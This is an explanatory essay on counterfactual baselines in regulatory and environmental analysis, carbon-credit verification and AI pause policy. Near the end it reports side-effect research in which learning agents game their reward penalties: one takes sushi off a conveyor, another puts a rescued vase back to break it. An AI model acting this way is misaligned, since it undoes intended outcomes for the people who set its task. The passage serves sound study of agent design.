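Proposals for AI impact statements have mostly concerned algorithms with narrower uses than frontier models. In *Disparate Impact in Big Data Policing* (2017), the legal scholar Andrew Selbst proposed that police departments write "algorithmic impact statements", modelled on environmental ones, before they adopt software that predicts crime. A department would compare how well the available options work and how much they discriminate. In 2018 the AI Now Institute proposed similar assessments for public agencies that use automated systems to make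 decisions, which would let outsiders examine the systems and comment. In both proposals the no-action alternative is fairly easy to describe, because the police or the agency would go on working as before. It is much harder to describe for a frontier model, because the model's absence would change what other developers build.

The Council's two meanings of no action would still help, because they show that the baseline changes with the proposal under review.

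| Proposal | What "no action" means | Where the company's next model appears |
|---|---|---|
| A company trains its next model | That training run does not happen | Only in the proposal |
| A company revises its safety framework | The present framework continues | In both, unless the revision would stop it |
| A government pauses development at home | Companies carry on under existing law | Only in the no-action alternative |
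| Several governments agree on a joint pause | Each country keeps its present policy | Only in the no-action alternative |

In the first row, the company has to show what its model would add, while in the last two the governments have to show what a pause would prevent. Neither arrangement is biased in itself, but the option described as the proposal gets most of the scrutiny, so the title of a single statement on "whether to pause" could be enough to favour one side.

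The rule about predictable actions by others transfers well to AI. A company that described a world without its model would have to say what its rivals would do, how quickly, and with what safeguards. The rule doesn't settle whether the company may count its rivals' risks in its own favour. The coal case suggests that it should at least not assume rivals would completely replace its model, and the oil case suggests that it should include the reactions that count against it. For example, if less careful rivals would gain customers during a pause, the company should also consider whether some of its customers would use no model at all, and whether the rivals would slow down without competitive pressure.

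Substitution could undo more of the benefit of restraint for some AI harms than it does for coal. Each ton of coal adds about the same amount of carbon dioxide, so replacing nine-tenths of the coal still avoids about a tenth of the emissions. But if a criminal needs only one model that can help with a particular attack, and a rival already sells one, withholding a second may prevent very little. AI is more like coal when the danger grows with the number of automated systems in use or with the speed of the race to develop AI. An impact statement would have to estimate substitution separately for each kind of harm.

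The toll road case points to a less obvious mistake, which is using a forecast that assumes a project goes ahead to describe a world without it. Suppose a company predicts that its closest rival will match its next model within four months, because the rival has usually taken about that long. The rival may have managed this partly by studying the company's products and published research, as the follower in Gan's two-country model learns from the leader. If the company stops, the rival loses some of that help and may need nine months or longer. The four-month forecast assumes that the company carries on, so it shouldn't be used to describe what happens if the company stops.

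People would probably argue about the statement of purpose and need as well. A company that defined its purpose as staying ahead of its competitors could reject every form of delay as failing to meet it. If it defined the purpose as giving people the benefits of more capable AI at an acceptable risk, it would have to consider a later start, a smaller model or a release to fewer users. Under the Council's old advice about alternatives outside an agency's powers, it would also have to consider a coordinated pause. The company cannot bring one about alone, but a legislator who read the impact statement might be able to help.

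Other parts of NEPA transfer badly to frontier AI. An impact statement normally covers one decision by one agency about one place, and the coal leases had mapped boundaries and a known tonnage. In frontier AI, companies in several countries make many decisions about training, internal use and release, each for their own reasons. Each decision might look minor in its own impact statement, and there might be no statement covering them all. Cumulative analysis was meant to deal with this problem, but Interior has just dropped the requirement to do it.

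The limit the Supreme Court set in *Seven County* would cause even more trouble. Most of the serious harm people fear from AI models would happen later and elsewhere, often because a third party misused them. A company that left out harms that were separate in time or place, or that depended on a third party, would have little to assess beyond the data centre. A railway regulator may have good reasons not to study oil refineries, which other authorities oversee, but those reasons are less convincing for AI if no other authority is responsible for the harms the statement omits.

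Who writes the statement also matters. Under NEPA a company may draft one for its own project, but the agency supervises the work, evaluates the result independently and takes responsibility for it. American judges defer to agencies partly because they see agencies as expert public bodies. A company that assessed its own model without agency oversight would have a weaker claim to deference. In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), Selbst warned that companies may absorb an assessment into their routine paperwork, but he still thought regulators could learn from the documents how companies make decisions.

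If the law copied NEPA's duty to disclose without adding a duty to choose a safer option, the company could still train the model, however demanding the required statement. A court's correction can also come too late to affect the decision. The Bureau of Land Management published its final statement on the Wyoming coal in July 2010, and the Tenth Circuit rejected its reasoning in September 2017. The court told the agency to revise the analysis but left the leases in force, and by then mining had already begun on three of them.

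## What baseline do the rules for regulatory analysis ask for?

A regulatory analysis starts from a rule that a government wants to impose, whereas an environmental impact statement starts from a project that somebody wants to carry out. Officials use the regulatory analysis to judge whether the rule's benefits are worth its costs. In most places, companies may train AI models without asking permission, so their work is normally part of the baseline, and a pause is the proposal that somebody has to defend.

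### The American rule

Since 1993, Executive Order 12866 has required US agencies to assess the costs and benefits of their most important rules. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews those rules, explains how in Circular A-4. The version now in use dates from 2003 and defines the baseline as the "best assessment of the way the world would look absent the proposed action".

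That assessment is usually a forecast. OMB tells agencies to consider how the market would evolve, how outside conditions would change, what effect other regulations would have and how far companies would comply with them. Suppose 40% of new trucks have automatic brakes today, and manufacturers would raise that to 70% by 2030 without a rule. If an agency requires the brakes on every new truck by 2030, it should count the benefits and costs of only the last 30 percentage points, not all 60. The brakes will also prevent fewer crashes if another agency has already ordered trucks to slow down, though this effect will be smaller if many drivers ignore the order.

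An agency may assume the future will resemble the present if that is its forecast, but it still has to include the future effects of existing programmes. If several baselines are reasonable and the choice between them would significantly change the results, the agency should consider using more than one. It must always measure both benefits and costs against the same baseline.

OMB's example is a 1998 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rule on disposing of PCBs, toxic chemicals once common in electrical equipment. One of the EPA's baselines was the text of its 1979 rule. Another was the policy it had enforced in the year before the revision. The agency had relaxed its policy over the years, especially by letting waste from shredded cars go to municipal landfills, and this had cut the programme's cost by more than $500 million a year. Much of the 1998 rule's apparent effect therefore depended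 on whether it was compared with the text of the 1979 rule or with the EPA's practice.

A similar problem arises when an agency writes a rule to carry out a law. If the rule merely restates a law that would take effect anyway, it changes nothing compared with a world that already has the law. In such cases, OMB tells agencies to use a pre-statute baseline, which is the world without the law. An agency that can separate out the parts of the rule where it had a choice may also assess those parts against a post-statute baseline, which includes the law.

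Suppose Congress ordered companies to stop training models above a certain size for two years and left an agency to decide how to inspect their data centres. The estimated cost of the agency's rule would cover only the inspections if measured against the post-statute baseline, but would also cover the pause if measured against the pre-statute baseline. An official who reported only the first figure would hide the cost of halting the industry's main activity.

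### The revision that lasted fifteen months

OMB's *Circular No. A-4* (2023) replaced the 2003 text in November 2023 but changed the advice on baselines only a little. George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center (2023) compared the draft with the original and found that OMB had kept many of the same ideas and added a recommendation to use a post-statute baseline in certain circumstances. The final text renamed the pre-statute and post-statute baselines "without-statute" and "with-statute" and let agencies use either, according to the Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4* (2023).

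The change that would have mattered more for AI concerns effects outside the United States. Under the 2003 circular, agencies focus on effects on US citizens and residents and report effects abroad separately. The 2023 version let them include effects abroad in the main total in some cases. If an American pause prevented a worldwide catastrophe, more than 90% of the people it protected would live outside the United States, so the 2003 approach would leave most of the benefit out of that total.

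The 2023 circular applied to proposed rules from 1 March 2024 and to most final rules from 1 January 2025. President Trump ordered its withdrawal at the end of January 2025, and OMB reinstated the 2003 version on 12 February. OMB's list of memoranda showed no later change to the circular as of July 2026, so agencies are presumably still using the 2003 version in December 2026.

Agencies have often followed the advice on baselines poorly. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University that is generally sceptical of regulation, scored the baselines in 72 rules from 2008 to 2010 and gave them an average of 2.4 out of 5. Fifteen analyses scored one because the agency asserted a baseline without evidence, and four scored zero because the baseline was unclear or missing. These scores are old, but they concern ordinary rules for familiar industries, where forecasting should be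 much easier than it is for frontier AI.

### Business as usual in Britain

British officials use HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026) to appraise public spending and regulation. Its baseline is "business as usual", the outcome they expect if current arrangements continue without the proposal. The Treasury stresses that this "does not mean doing nothing", because people and companies will still pursue their own aims and public bodies will still spend their budgets. It calls results that would have happened anyway "deadweight" and results that the proposal causes "additionality". In the truck example, the brakes that manufacturers would have fitted without a rule are deadweight.

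Officials usually draw up a shortlist of about five options. It must always include business as usual, even if that is completely unacceptable, because the other options are compared against it. The shortlist normally also includes a "do minimum" option, which, unlike business as usual, has to achieve the government's objectives, but does no more than that.

A proposal can look much better compared with business as usual than with the do-minimum option. In the earlier invented example, the risk of catastrophe is 10% if all developers proceed and 6% if they all pause for five years. Suppose the government's objective is a risk of 7% or less, and the do-minimum option is to make companies pass a safety test before training a large model, which would bring the risk to 7%. The pause lowers the risk by four percentage points compared with business as usual but by only one compared with the test,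 which may cost far less. An appraisal that listed only the pause and business as usual would not show this.

The Treasury also advises officials to present results in absolute terms rather than setting business as usual to zero. In the example, this means reporting risks of 10%, 7% and 6%, not changes of 0, −3 and −4 percentage points. The differences between the options are the same either way, but a reader who sees only the changes may think "carry on" is safe because it is marked zero, or not realise that "pause" still carries a 6% risk.

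### "No policy change" in the European Union

The European Commission's *'Better regulation' toolbox 2025* (2025) calls the baseline a "no-policy-change" scenario. It covers the national, EU and global policies that officials assume will remain in force, as well as expected changes in population, the economy and technology. It can also include relevant Commission proposals that have not yet become law. Including a proposal makes sense if it is sure to pass, but otherwise the baseline may contain a law that is never enacted.

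The Commission uses the example of a rule that makes cars 10% more fuel-efficient to show why it is important to project the baseline forward. If people keep driving as much as they do now, emissions should eventually fall by about 10%. If total mileage grows by 20%, emissions end up about 8% above today's level (1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08), but still 10% lower than they would have been without the rule. Somebody who compared the result with today's emissions would wrongly conclude that the rule had increased them.

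The toolbox also covers laws with a sunset clause, which sets a date for the law to expire. Officials can assume in the baseline that the law expires, so that renewing it counts as a new policy with its own effects. The Commission suggests this when an evaluation has found the law ineffective, unless there is a clear political commitment to continue it. Officials can also assume that the law continues, for example because an evaluation has found it effective. They should then usually include repeal as an option, because the analysis would otherwise not show what difference renewal makes.

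In April 2026, the European Commission announced a reform of its whole system in *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026). It began applying the new approach immediately but said it would do so gradually until it had revised the guidelines and the toolbox. In September, The Good Lobby was still pressing for changes to the coming guidelines in *The Commission’s response to our demand* (2026), and the EESC, an official EU advisory body, still referred to the Commission's "plans" in *Better regulation does not mean deregulation* (2026). The 2025 toolbox therefore still seems to be the current guidance on baselines.

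Part of the reform covers urgent proposals, which might well include emergency AI rules. In exceptional cases the Commission may skip the usual procedure and publish a shorter document up to three months after the proposal. The document must define the problem, describe the chosen approach and assess its main effects, including costs and benefits. The list of required contents does not mention a baseline, although nobody can estimate costs and benefits without one. EEB, a network of environmental groups, complains in *The Commission wants Better Regulation, but for whom?* that the reform does not systematically count the costs of inaction, such as pollution. A properly projected baseline would include those costs, so the complaint is most serious for urgent cases in which officials might leave the baseline unstated.

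### A power-plant rule that raised and lowered emissions

In 2015 the EPA issued the Clean Power Plan, which limited carbon dioxide from existing power plants. The Supreme Court suspended the plan in February 2016, before it took effect. In August 2018 the EPA proposed to replace it with the much weaker Affordable Clean Energy rule, which mainly required coal plants to get more electricity out of the fuel they burned.

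The EPA analyzed the proposed rule against two baselines, one with the Clean Power Plan in force and one without it. Compared with the plan, the new rule would raise carbon dioxide emissions, and the EPA estimated that the accompanying increase in air pollution would cause between 470 and 1,400 additional premature deaths a year by 2030. Compared with no plan, the new rule would lower carbon dioxide emissions in 2030 by up to 1.5%.

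People deciding whether to replace the plan needed the first comparison, while people who believed the courts would strike it down anyway had reason to prefer the second. The plan had been formally adopted but had never operated, so neither baseline was obviously wrong. The EPA published both comparisons, as OMB recommends.

When the EPA issued the final rule in June 2019, it repealed the Clean Power Plan as a separate step and measured the new rule against a world without the plan. Against that baseline, the rule would cut emissions by 11 million short tons in 2030 and bring net benefits of $120 million to $730 million a year. The EPA also argued that repealing the plan would probably change little, because power companies were already switching to cheaper gas and renewable energy. There was good evidence for this forecast, since the plan had aimed to bring the industry's emissions 32% below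 their 2005 level by 2030, and the industry reached roughly that level in 2019 without it.

Splitting the decision into a repeal and a replacement still carried a risk. Once an agency has repealed an old rule, it can assess the replacement against a baseline of no rule, and even a very weak replacement will look like an improvement. Any harm from the repeal is then counted only in the analysis of the repeal, so if the agency mistakenly forecasts no harm there, it leaves the harm out of both analyses.

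### A tax law that raised and lowered the deficit

Changing the baseline produced a larger reversal in the estimated deficit effect of the tax law that President Trump signed on 4 July 2025, often called the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the budget effects of legislation for Congress, calculated that the law would increase deficits by about $3.4 trillion between 2025 and 2034. The CBO also calculated that it would reduce deficits by about $0.4 trillion when measured against a different baseline that the Senate had chosen.

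The difference of nearly $3.8 trillion came from tax cuts that Congress passed in 2017 and scheduled to expire at the end of 2025. The CBO usually uses a "current law" baseline, under which temporary tax cuts expire on schedule, so extending them loses a great deal of revenue. The Senate used a "current policy" baseline, under which the government keeps taxing people as it does now. Because that baseline already includes the cuts, extending them costs nothing.

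The current-law baseline estimates how much revenue the government would collect if Congress did nothing. The current-policy baseline is closer to what taxpayers experience, since an extension leaves their tax rates where they were. Many politicians had also expected Congress to extend at least some of the cuts. Republicans were using a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget bills by a simple majority but generally bars them from increasing deficits beyond the period the budget covers, in this case ten years. By using a baseline that treated the 2017 cuts as already permanent, they could extend the cuts permanently without appearing to break that limit.

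A more serious objection is that the baseline changed between 2017 and 2025. The official estimate for the 2017 law was only about $1.5 trillion over ten years, partly because many of the cuts ended after 2025. If the extension is then counted as free because the cuts are "current policy", the cost of the later years appears in neither estimate. Either baseline is defensible, but switching between them omits a real cost. Adding a repeal option, as the toolbox advises when the baseline assumes renewal, would have revealed the missing $3.8 trillion. Here the CBO revealed it by publishing both estimates.

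### Official analyses of AI rules

The European Commission published an impact assessment with its proposal for the AI Act in April 2021. In the baseline, the EU passed no general law on AI. Existing laws on privacy, discrimination and product safety still applied, and revisions already under way, such as new rules for machinery, went ahead. The Commission expected that AI would spread, that risks to safety and fundamental rights would grow with it, and that member states would start to write conflicting national rules. It compared this baseline with options ranging from a voluntary label to obligations for every AI system, and preferred binding rules for high-risk uses and voluntary codes for the rest.

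The Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost roughly €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000. It described the main benefits, such as fewer violations of people's rights, largely in words. The baseline also affects the cost figure. If a careful company would have tested its system and kept records without the law, that spending is deadweight in the Treasury's sense, and the analysis should not attribute the cost or the resulting safety to the law.

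We can learn little about frontier AI from this assessment, because the 2021 proposal contained no separate obligations for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, added those obligations during the negotiations. In its 2026 reform, the European Commission criticised the Council for never having assessed the impact of its own substantial amendments, and Parliament for no longer assessing any of its amendments, though it used to assess some. The analysis of a law can then become "incomplete and potentially misleading". The EU's main rules for frontier models thus became law without a Commission impact assessment that compared them with not regulating such models.

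When the Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay and simplify parts of the AI Act, the Act was already in force, so the baseline included its obligations. The Commission could therefore count removing them as a saving for business, though in 2021 they had been a cost of acting. A full analysis of the delay would also have to count the protection people lose during it, because the baseline now included the Act's benefits as well as its costs.

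In the United States, the Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 requiring companies developing the most powerful models to report regularly on their plans and safety tests. It estimated that the paperwork would take about 5,000 hours a year in total, but gave no figure for how much the reports might reduce the risk of an attack or an accident. The rule never became final. None of these European or American documents compares a pause with continued development, so an official analysis of a pause would need an almost entirely new baseline.

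### Why a pause becomes the action

The main reason is that an analysis assesses the decision its author has to make. An agency considering a pause decides whether to impose a rule, while an agency reviewing a bridge on federal land decides whether to permit a project. If Congress required a licence for large training runs, an agency would decide whether to permit each run, and training would become the action that the analysis assesses.

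Under this baseline, supporters of a rule have to justify it, but nobody has to justify continuing without it. Executive Order 12866 tells agencies to adopt a rule only after a reasoned determination that its benefits justify its costs. The British guidance asks officials to begin with a "case for change", which includes the reasons why businesses cannot achieve the desired result by themselves. Supporters of a pause can point to coordination failure, which HM Treasury lists among the standard grounds for government action. Companies that would all slow down together but not alone are a good example of it.

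Another invented example illustrates the burden of proof. Suppose a one-year pause would cost $300 billion and a catastrophe would cost $30 trillion. The pause's expected benefit would cover its cost if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by at least one percentage point. OMB calls this a break-even analysis, and the Treasury calls the one-point threshold a switching value. Suppose the evidence puts the reduction somewhere between zero and four points, and nobody can narrow that range.

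| | Pause is the action | Training is the action |
|---|---|---|
| Who must prove their case | The agency | The company |
| What they must show | The pause lowers risk by at least one point | Waiting would lower risk by less than one point |
| Result if they cannot | Training continues | Training waits |

Neither side can prove its case with this evidence, so the outcome depends entirely on which side has the burden of proof. An analyst who was free to use her best estimate would recommend the pause in either column if she thought a reduction of two points was most likely. The choice of action matters when decision makers treat an unproven effect as zero. They are likely to do this often with catastrophic risks from AI, because there are few past events to count, while lost sales and cancelled data centres are easier to put into dollars.

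Treating the project as the action doesn't by itself reverse the burden of proof, since under NEPA an agency may still approve a harmful project. Under U.S. drug licensing law, by contrast, a company that wants to sell a new drug must first present evidence that the drug is safe and effective, and if the evidence is inconclusive, the drug stays off the market. Putting the burden of proof on AI companies therefore requires both a different baseline and a rule for what happens when the evidence is inconclusive.

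Even when officials take continued development as the baseline, their assumptions about it can greatly affect the result. HM Treasury warns that overestimating the costs and risks of business as usual makes government action look too attractive, and that underestimating them does the opposite. The RPC (2020), the independent committee that reviews British regulatory assessments, has found that voluntary action by businesses can make baselines difficult to set. The estimated risk that a pause could remove is smaller if officials assume that every AI company will fully follow its published safety framework than if they expect companies to weaken those frameworks under pressure from rivals. OMB's instruction to consider actual compliance with existing regulations suggests that it would be sensible to look at how well companies have kept such promises so far.

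The baseline changes again once a pause is in force. When an agency reviews an existing regulation, OMB generally recommends a baseline in which the regulation stays as it is. Lifting the pause would then be the action, and an agency that wanted to lift it would have to show that the benefits of resuming development justified the added risk. People who prefer existing arrangements might accept keeping the pause more readily than a new restriction, even though the facts about the models would be the same.

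A pause with an end date would raise the same problem as the 2017 tax cuts. Suppose Congress passed a two-year pause and its supporters counted only two years of lost benefits. If Congress later extended it for eight years and supporters used "current policy" as the baseline, the extension would appear to sacrifice no benefits, and neither estimate would include the eight years of lost medical research or economic growth. Opponents could do something similar. They could assume a ten-year pause when Congress first debated it, then switch to a current-law baseline, under which the pause ends after two years, so that letting it lapse would appear to add no risk.

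## Should a baseline stay fixed or move with events?

Switching baselines partway through a policy can hide harm, but keeping the same one for years can also mislead. Suppose hospital admissions for breathing problems fall from 1,000 a year to 700 in the five years after a city bans wood stoves, but cheaper gas heating would have cut them to 800 anyway. The ban prevented 300 admissions compared with the static baseline of 1,000, but only 100 compared with the dynamic baseline of 800.

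The figure of 100 is the better estimate of what the ban did, but 1,000 has advantages. Anyone can look it up, the mayor can't revise it after seeing the results, and everybody knows from the first day what will count as success. This matters most when somebody's pay depends on the result. Under a dynamic baseline, people who did good work may earn nothing because other places improved just as much.

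A dynamic baseline has to be estimated, either by forecasting in advance (*ex ante*) or by comparing with similar places afterwards (*ex post*). It can also come to include damage already done. Suppose a factory's waste kills 5% of the fish in a river every year, and an inspector compares each year's fish count with the previous year's. The inspector never sees more than a 5% loss, yet after ten years about 40% of the fish are gone. In principle, a dynamic baseline would still contain those fish because it leaves out everything the factory did, but people update baselines from what they observe, which may include the damage.

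Forest carbon credits provide unusually good evidence on whether a baseline should stay fixed or move with events, because developers set baselines in advance and sold credits against them, and researchers later checked those baselines against real forests.

### How a forest project forecasts deforestation

Projects known as REDD+ (for "reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation") protect a tropical forest and sell credits for the carbon dioxide this keeps out of the air. Each credit stands for one tonne, and a company can buy it to offset a tonne of its own emissions. The number of credits depends on the baseline:

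credits = emissions in the baseline − actual emissions − leakage

Leakage is the clearing that a project merely pushes somewhere else. The higher the baseline, the more credits the developer can sell.

*Methodological issues with deforestation baselines compromise the integrity of carbon offsets* (West, Bomfim and Haya, 2024) examines the four methods behind most of these baselines. Verra, which runs the largest certification scheme in the voluntary market, had approved all four. The project developer first picks a reference region, a larger area that should face similar pressures, then measures how much forest it lost in the past, often over ten years, and extends the average or the trend into the future. Two of the methods give the project a proportional share of the forecast loss. The other two are more popular and use a map of deforestation risk. They assign the forecast loss to the riskiest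 patches first and count only the loss that falls inside the project.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reference region of 500,000 hectares has been losing 5,000 hectares of forest a year. A project of 100,000 hectares gets a proportional baseline of 1,000. If it loses only 300, the developer earns credits for 700 hectares. Now suppose a government crackdown on illegal logging cuts the region's loss to 2,000 hectares. The project's share would have been 400, so it saved only 100 hectares, but the developer still earns credits for 700 because the baseline is fixed. If fires instead raise the region's loss to 8,000, the project's share would have been 1,600, so it saved 1,300 hectares, and the developer again earns credits for 700.

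Such a baseline assumes that the forest will shrink at a rate fixed in advance, usually for ten years. It is therefore as uncertain as any forecast, yet it cannot respond to events. It also lacks the main advantage of a static baseline, which is that people can simply look it up. When West, Bomfim and Haya applied the four methods to four real projects, the highest baseline for each project was on average more than 14 times the lowest. Fixing the baseline stops people from manipulating it later, but a project developer can still manipulate it beforehand by choosing among approved methods.

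### Comparing the forecasts with real forests

In 2020, West, Börner and colleagues tested the baselines of 12 projects in *Overstated carbon emission reductions from voluntary REDD+ projects in the Brazilian Amazon*. For each project they built a "synthetic control", a weighted mixture of other rural properties that resembled the project in accessibility, terrain and past deforestation. They chose these properties using past data, but the baseline was the amount of forest the properties lost while the project was running, so it included the effects of any change in crop prices, exchange rates or law enforcement across the whole region.

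The team first tested the method on the years before the projects began, and it reproduced the projects' deforestation reasonably well in 10 of the 12 cases. Once the projects were running, only four consistently lost less forest than their controls, and only one of those four had a gap larger than the gaps the method produced for properties with no project. The developers had forecast up to 24.8 million credits by 2017, and 5.4 million had reached the market. Deforestation across the Brazilian Amazon had fallen sharply between 2004 and 2012 after the government acted against it, so developers who extended the earlier rates were in effect claiming credit for reductions that came from government action.

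That fall might have made Brazil a special case. *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* (West, Wunder and colleagues, 2023) therefore applied the method to Peru, Colombia, Cambodia and three African countries, none of which had seen a similar nationwide fall. In the published version, eight of 26 project sites showed some evidence of less deforestation than their controls. The developers had expected 89 million credits by 2020. According to CIFOR, a forestry research organisation, the team estimated that 5.4 million of them, or 6.1%, would reflect additional cuts in emissions. Mongabay's *REDD projects falling far short of claimed carbon cuts study finds* (2023) reported that 68% of the credits came from projects that had not significantly reduced deforestation.

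The projects may still have done some good. *A global evaluation of the effectiveness of voluntary REDD+ projects* (Guizar-Coutiño et al., 2022) compared small patches of forest inside 40 projects with similar patches elsewhere, and found that the projects had cut deforestation by 47% over their first five years. The reductions were small in absolute terms because most of these forests were already losing little. If a forest would have lost 0.4% a year and instead loses 0.2%, the project has halved its deforestation. But a developer who claims the forest would have lost 1.2% earns five times as many credits as the project deserves.

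### Objections to the controls

Verra objected that synthetic controls are also guesses about something nobody can observe. In *A non-dogmatic critique of West et al. (2023)* (2023), Verra argued that researchers make many choices when they build a control and could pick the ones that give the result they want. It also pointed out that some controls were hundreds of kilometres from the project, probably in a different kind of forest.

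Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023), in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*, made the most detailed case against the 2023 results. Several of them work for a forest-mapping company, and one sits on a Verra advisory group, but their objections are specific enough to check. They began with the satellite data. If the satellites miss some real clearing and wrongly flag some intact forest, and do so equally in projects and controls, then:

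measured difference = true difference × (share of clearing detected − share of intact forest wrongly flagged)

According to another study, the shares may be 19% and 8% in the drier parts of Africa. With those shares, a project that stopped all clearing would appear to have stopped only 11% of it. In wet tropical forest, the shares are about 83% and 0.2%, so the data would understate a project's effect by only 17%.

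Mitchard and colleagues also found controls that were poor matches. One project in the Democratic Republic of the Congo protected dense rainforest from a logging concession, but three of its four control areas were mostly savanna and none lay in a logging concession. When they removed one step from the procedure for choosing controls, the results for seven sites reversed. One Colombian project went from 7,000 hectares less deforestation than its control to 2,500 hectares more.

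Finally, they noted that the 89 million credits were forecasts and that developers had issued only about 65 million. Correcting this and a second calculation error raises the share of genuine credits from 6.1% to 9.8%. Adding the wet-forest correction for the satellite data would bring it to about 12%, twice the original figure, but most of the credits would still be unjustified. The poor matches are a more serious problem, because nobody can say in advance how much the result would change with better controls.

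Other researchers have since tried different controls. *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) combined six evaluations, covering 44 projects, that used several methods and three sets of satellite data. Deforestation was lower than in the controls in 36 of the projects, but the developers had together claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evaluations supported. Without the nine projects that issued the most credits, the ratio falls to about 4. West is one of the paper's authors and led two of the six evaluations, so it isn't a fully independent check, but the results no longer depend on his choice of controls.

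The paper also answers part of the satellite objection. A European dataset detected more deforestation inside the projects (a median of 0.26% a year) than the developers' own maps (0.17%). This shows that over-crediting also appears without the dataset that Mitchard and colleagues criticised, though that dataset may still be flawed. Projects and controls could also differ in ways that weren't measured. *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects* (2026) applied nine statistical approaches to 36 projects and ranked them in much the same order each time, with most of the effects close to zero.

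Verra is right that no control can reveal the true counterfactual, but methods that use controls proved reliable when researchers tested them on simulated landscapes with a known rate of deforestation. The developers' forecasts also had identifiable faults. Among 17 projects with enough data, the reference regions were easier to reach and less forested than the projects, so they were more exposed to clearing. Swinfield and colleagues attribute more of the excess to the forecasting models than to the choice of region, though they consider the split very uncertain.

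### Moving the baseline

Newer certification methods don't let the developer choose the reference region. They use the average deforestation rate across a whole jurisdiction over the past five or six years, calculated by independent analysts. This should prevent a good deal of manipulation, but it still relies on the past rate continuing. In jurisdictions without such programmes, actual deforestation has differed from forecasts of this kind by as much as 100%. Governments might also be more likely to join a programme when they expect deforestation to fall anyway.

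Swinfield and colleagues want developers of forest carbon projects to receive credits based only on *ex post* comparisons. Certification methods for tree planting and for better management of working forests are now adopting baselines updated from observed control areas. Methods for avoided deforestation had not done so by April 2026, partly because investors want to know in advance how many credits a project will yield. With an updated baseline, a community could protect its forest perfectly and still earn little because clearing stopped across the region.

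Observed controls also have weaknesses. Somebody could clear a control area on purpose to make a project look good, and a long project may outlast every suitable control. Loggers displaced by a project may also move into the control area. The baseline then rises because of harm the project caused, and the project earns credits for it. Checking for leakage near the project catches only some of this.

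### Baselines for AI agents

Programmers face a similar choice when they want an AI agent to do a task without causing unnecessary damage. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, studied agents that learn from rewards, and subtracted a penalty for side effects at every step:

total reward = task reward − β × (distance between the actual state and the baseline state)

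The number β sets how heavily side effects count. The researchers tried several measures of distance, most of them based on how many options the agent has closed off compared with the baseline. They also tried three baselines in small grid worlds.

The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. In one test, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a customer, and the agent only has to walk to a goal elsewhere in the room. Once the customer eats the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, so the agent incurs a penalty for something it didn't do. With two of the three distance measures, the agent learned to take the sushi off the belt.

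The inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never done anything. It solves the sushi problem, since the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. In another test, the agent earns a reward for saving a vase from falling off the end of a belt. The vase breaks in the inaction baseline, so an intact vase counts as a deviation for as long as it survives. Under several versions of the penalty for deviations, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break.

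The stepwise inaction baseline compares the world with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The penalty for moving the vase then comes once, at the same moment as the reward, and the agent has no reason to undo its work. This baseline passed both tests. But if an agent driving a car on a winding road does nothing for a moment, the car crashes. The agent therefore incurs no penalty for spilling a passenger's coffee, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Steering along the road would be a more sensible default, but such a default is hard to define for every task.

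The stepwise baseline, like the river inspector's, can also come to include damage. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole at the next comparison, and by the time it breaks, the baseline includes a broken vase. Krakovna and colleagues therefore had the program simulate what would follow from each state if the agent did nothing more, and compared the simulated futures. This required a perfect model of the environment, which is easy to write for a grid world but unavailable almost everywhere else.

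Krakovna's later work, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), proposes rewarding an agent for staying able to do other tasks it might be given later. The method still needs a baseline, a default course of action, to filter out losses the agent didn't cause. The paper proves that this filtering removes the incentive to interfere with events such as the sushi dinner, at least in deterministic environments. But it takes the default as given and leaves how to choose it to future work.

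### Has AI accelerated AI research?

Anthropic had to settle a similar question about the pace of AI progress in the July 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sets a threshold for automated research, beyond which Anthropic recommends much stronger safeguards across the industry. A company crosses the threshold if its models become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation.

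Dramatic acceleration means at least double the normal rate of progress, and "normal" has two meanings here. Let P be the fastest rate that Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the research. Let E be the rate it would expect today without much help from AI. P is a static baseline and E is a dynamic one. The actual rate, R, has to be at least double both:

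R ≥ 2 × the larger of P and E

Doubling the rate of progress is a demanding standard because it requires two years' worth of normal progress in one year. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling that rate means achieving the ninefold gain twice in one year, which is an 81-fold gain. Making researchers twice as productive would not necessarily achieve this.

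The revision dealt with a case in which P and E lead to different results. Suppose progress is steady or slowing, but Anthropic estimates that it would be far slower without AI tools. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, so E alone cannot trigger it. The threshold is meant to detect the start of a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up the creation of still better AI. Anthropic reasons that if other causes keep slowing research as much as AI speeds it up, there is a strong case for expecting the present trend to continue.

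To test this reasoning, suppose P is 1, and progress without AI tools gets harder every year while the tools improve.

| Year | Progress without AI help (E) | Speed-up from AI | Actual progress (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1× | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.25× | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2× | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 2.5× | 1.0 |

From year 3 onwards, AI at least doubles the rate of progress compared with E, but actual progress never exceeds P. Somebody who wants to know how much time remains to prepare for the next generation of models should look at R, which has not changed. Anthropic's choice seems right for that purpose, because an alarm in year 3 would be about an acceleration that nobody outside the laboratories could see.

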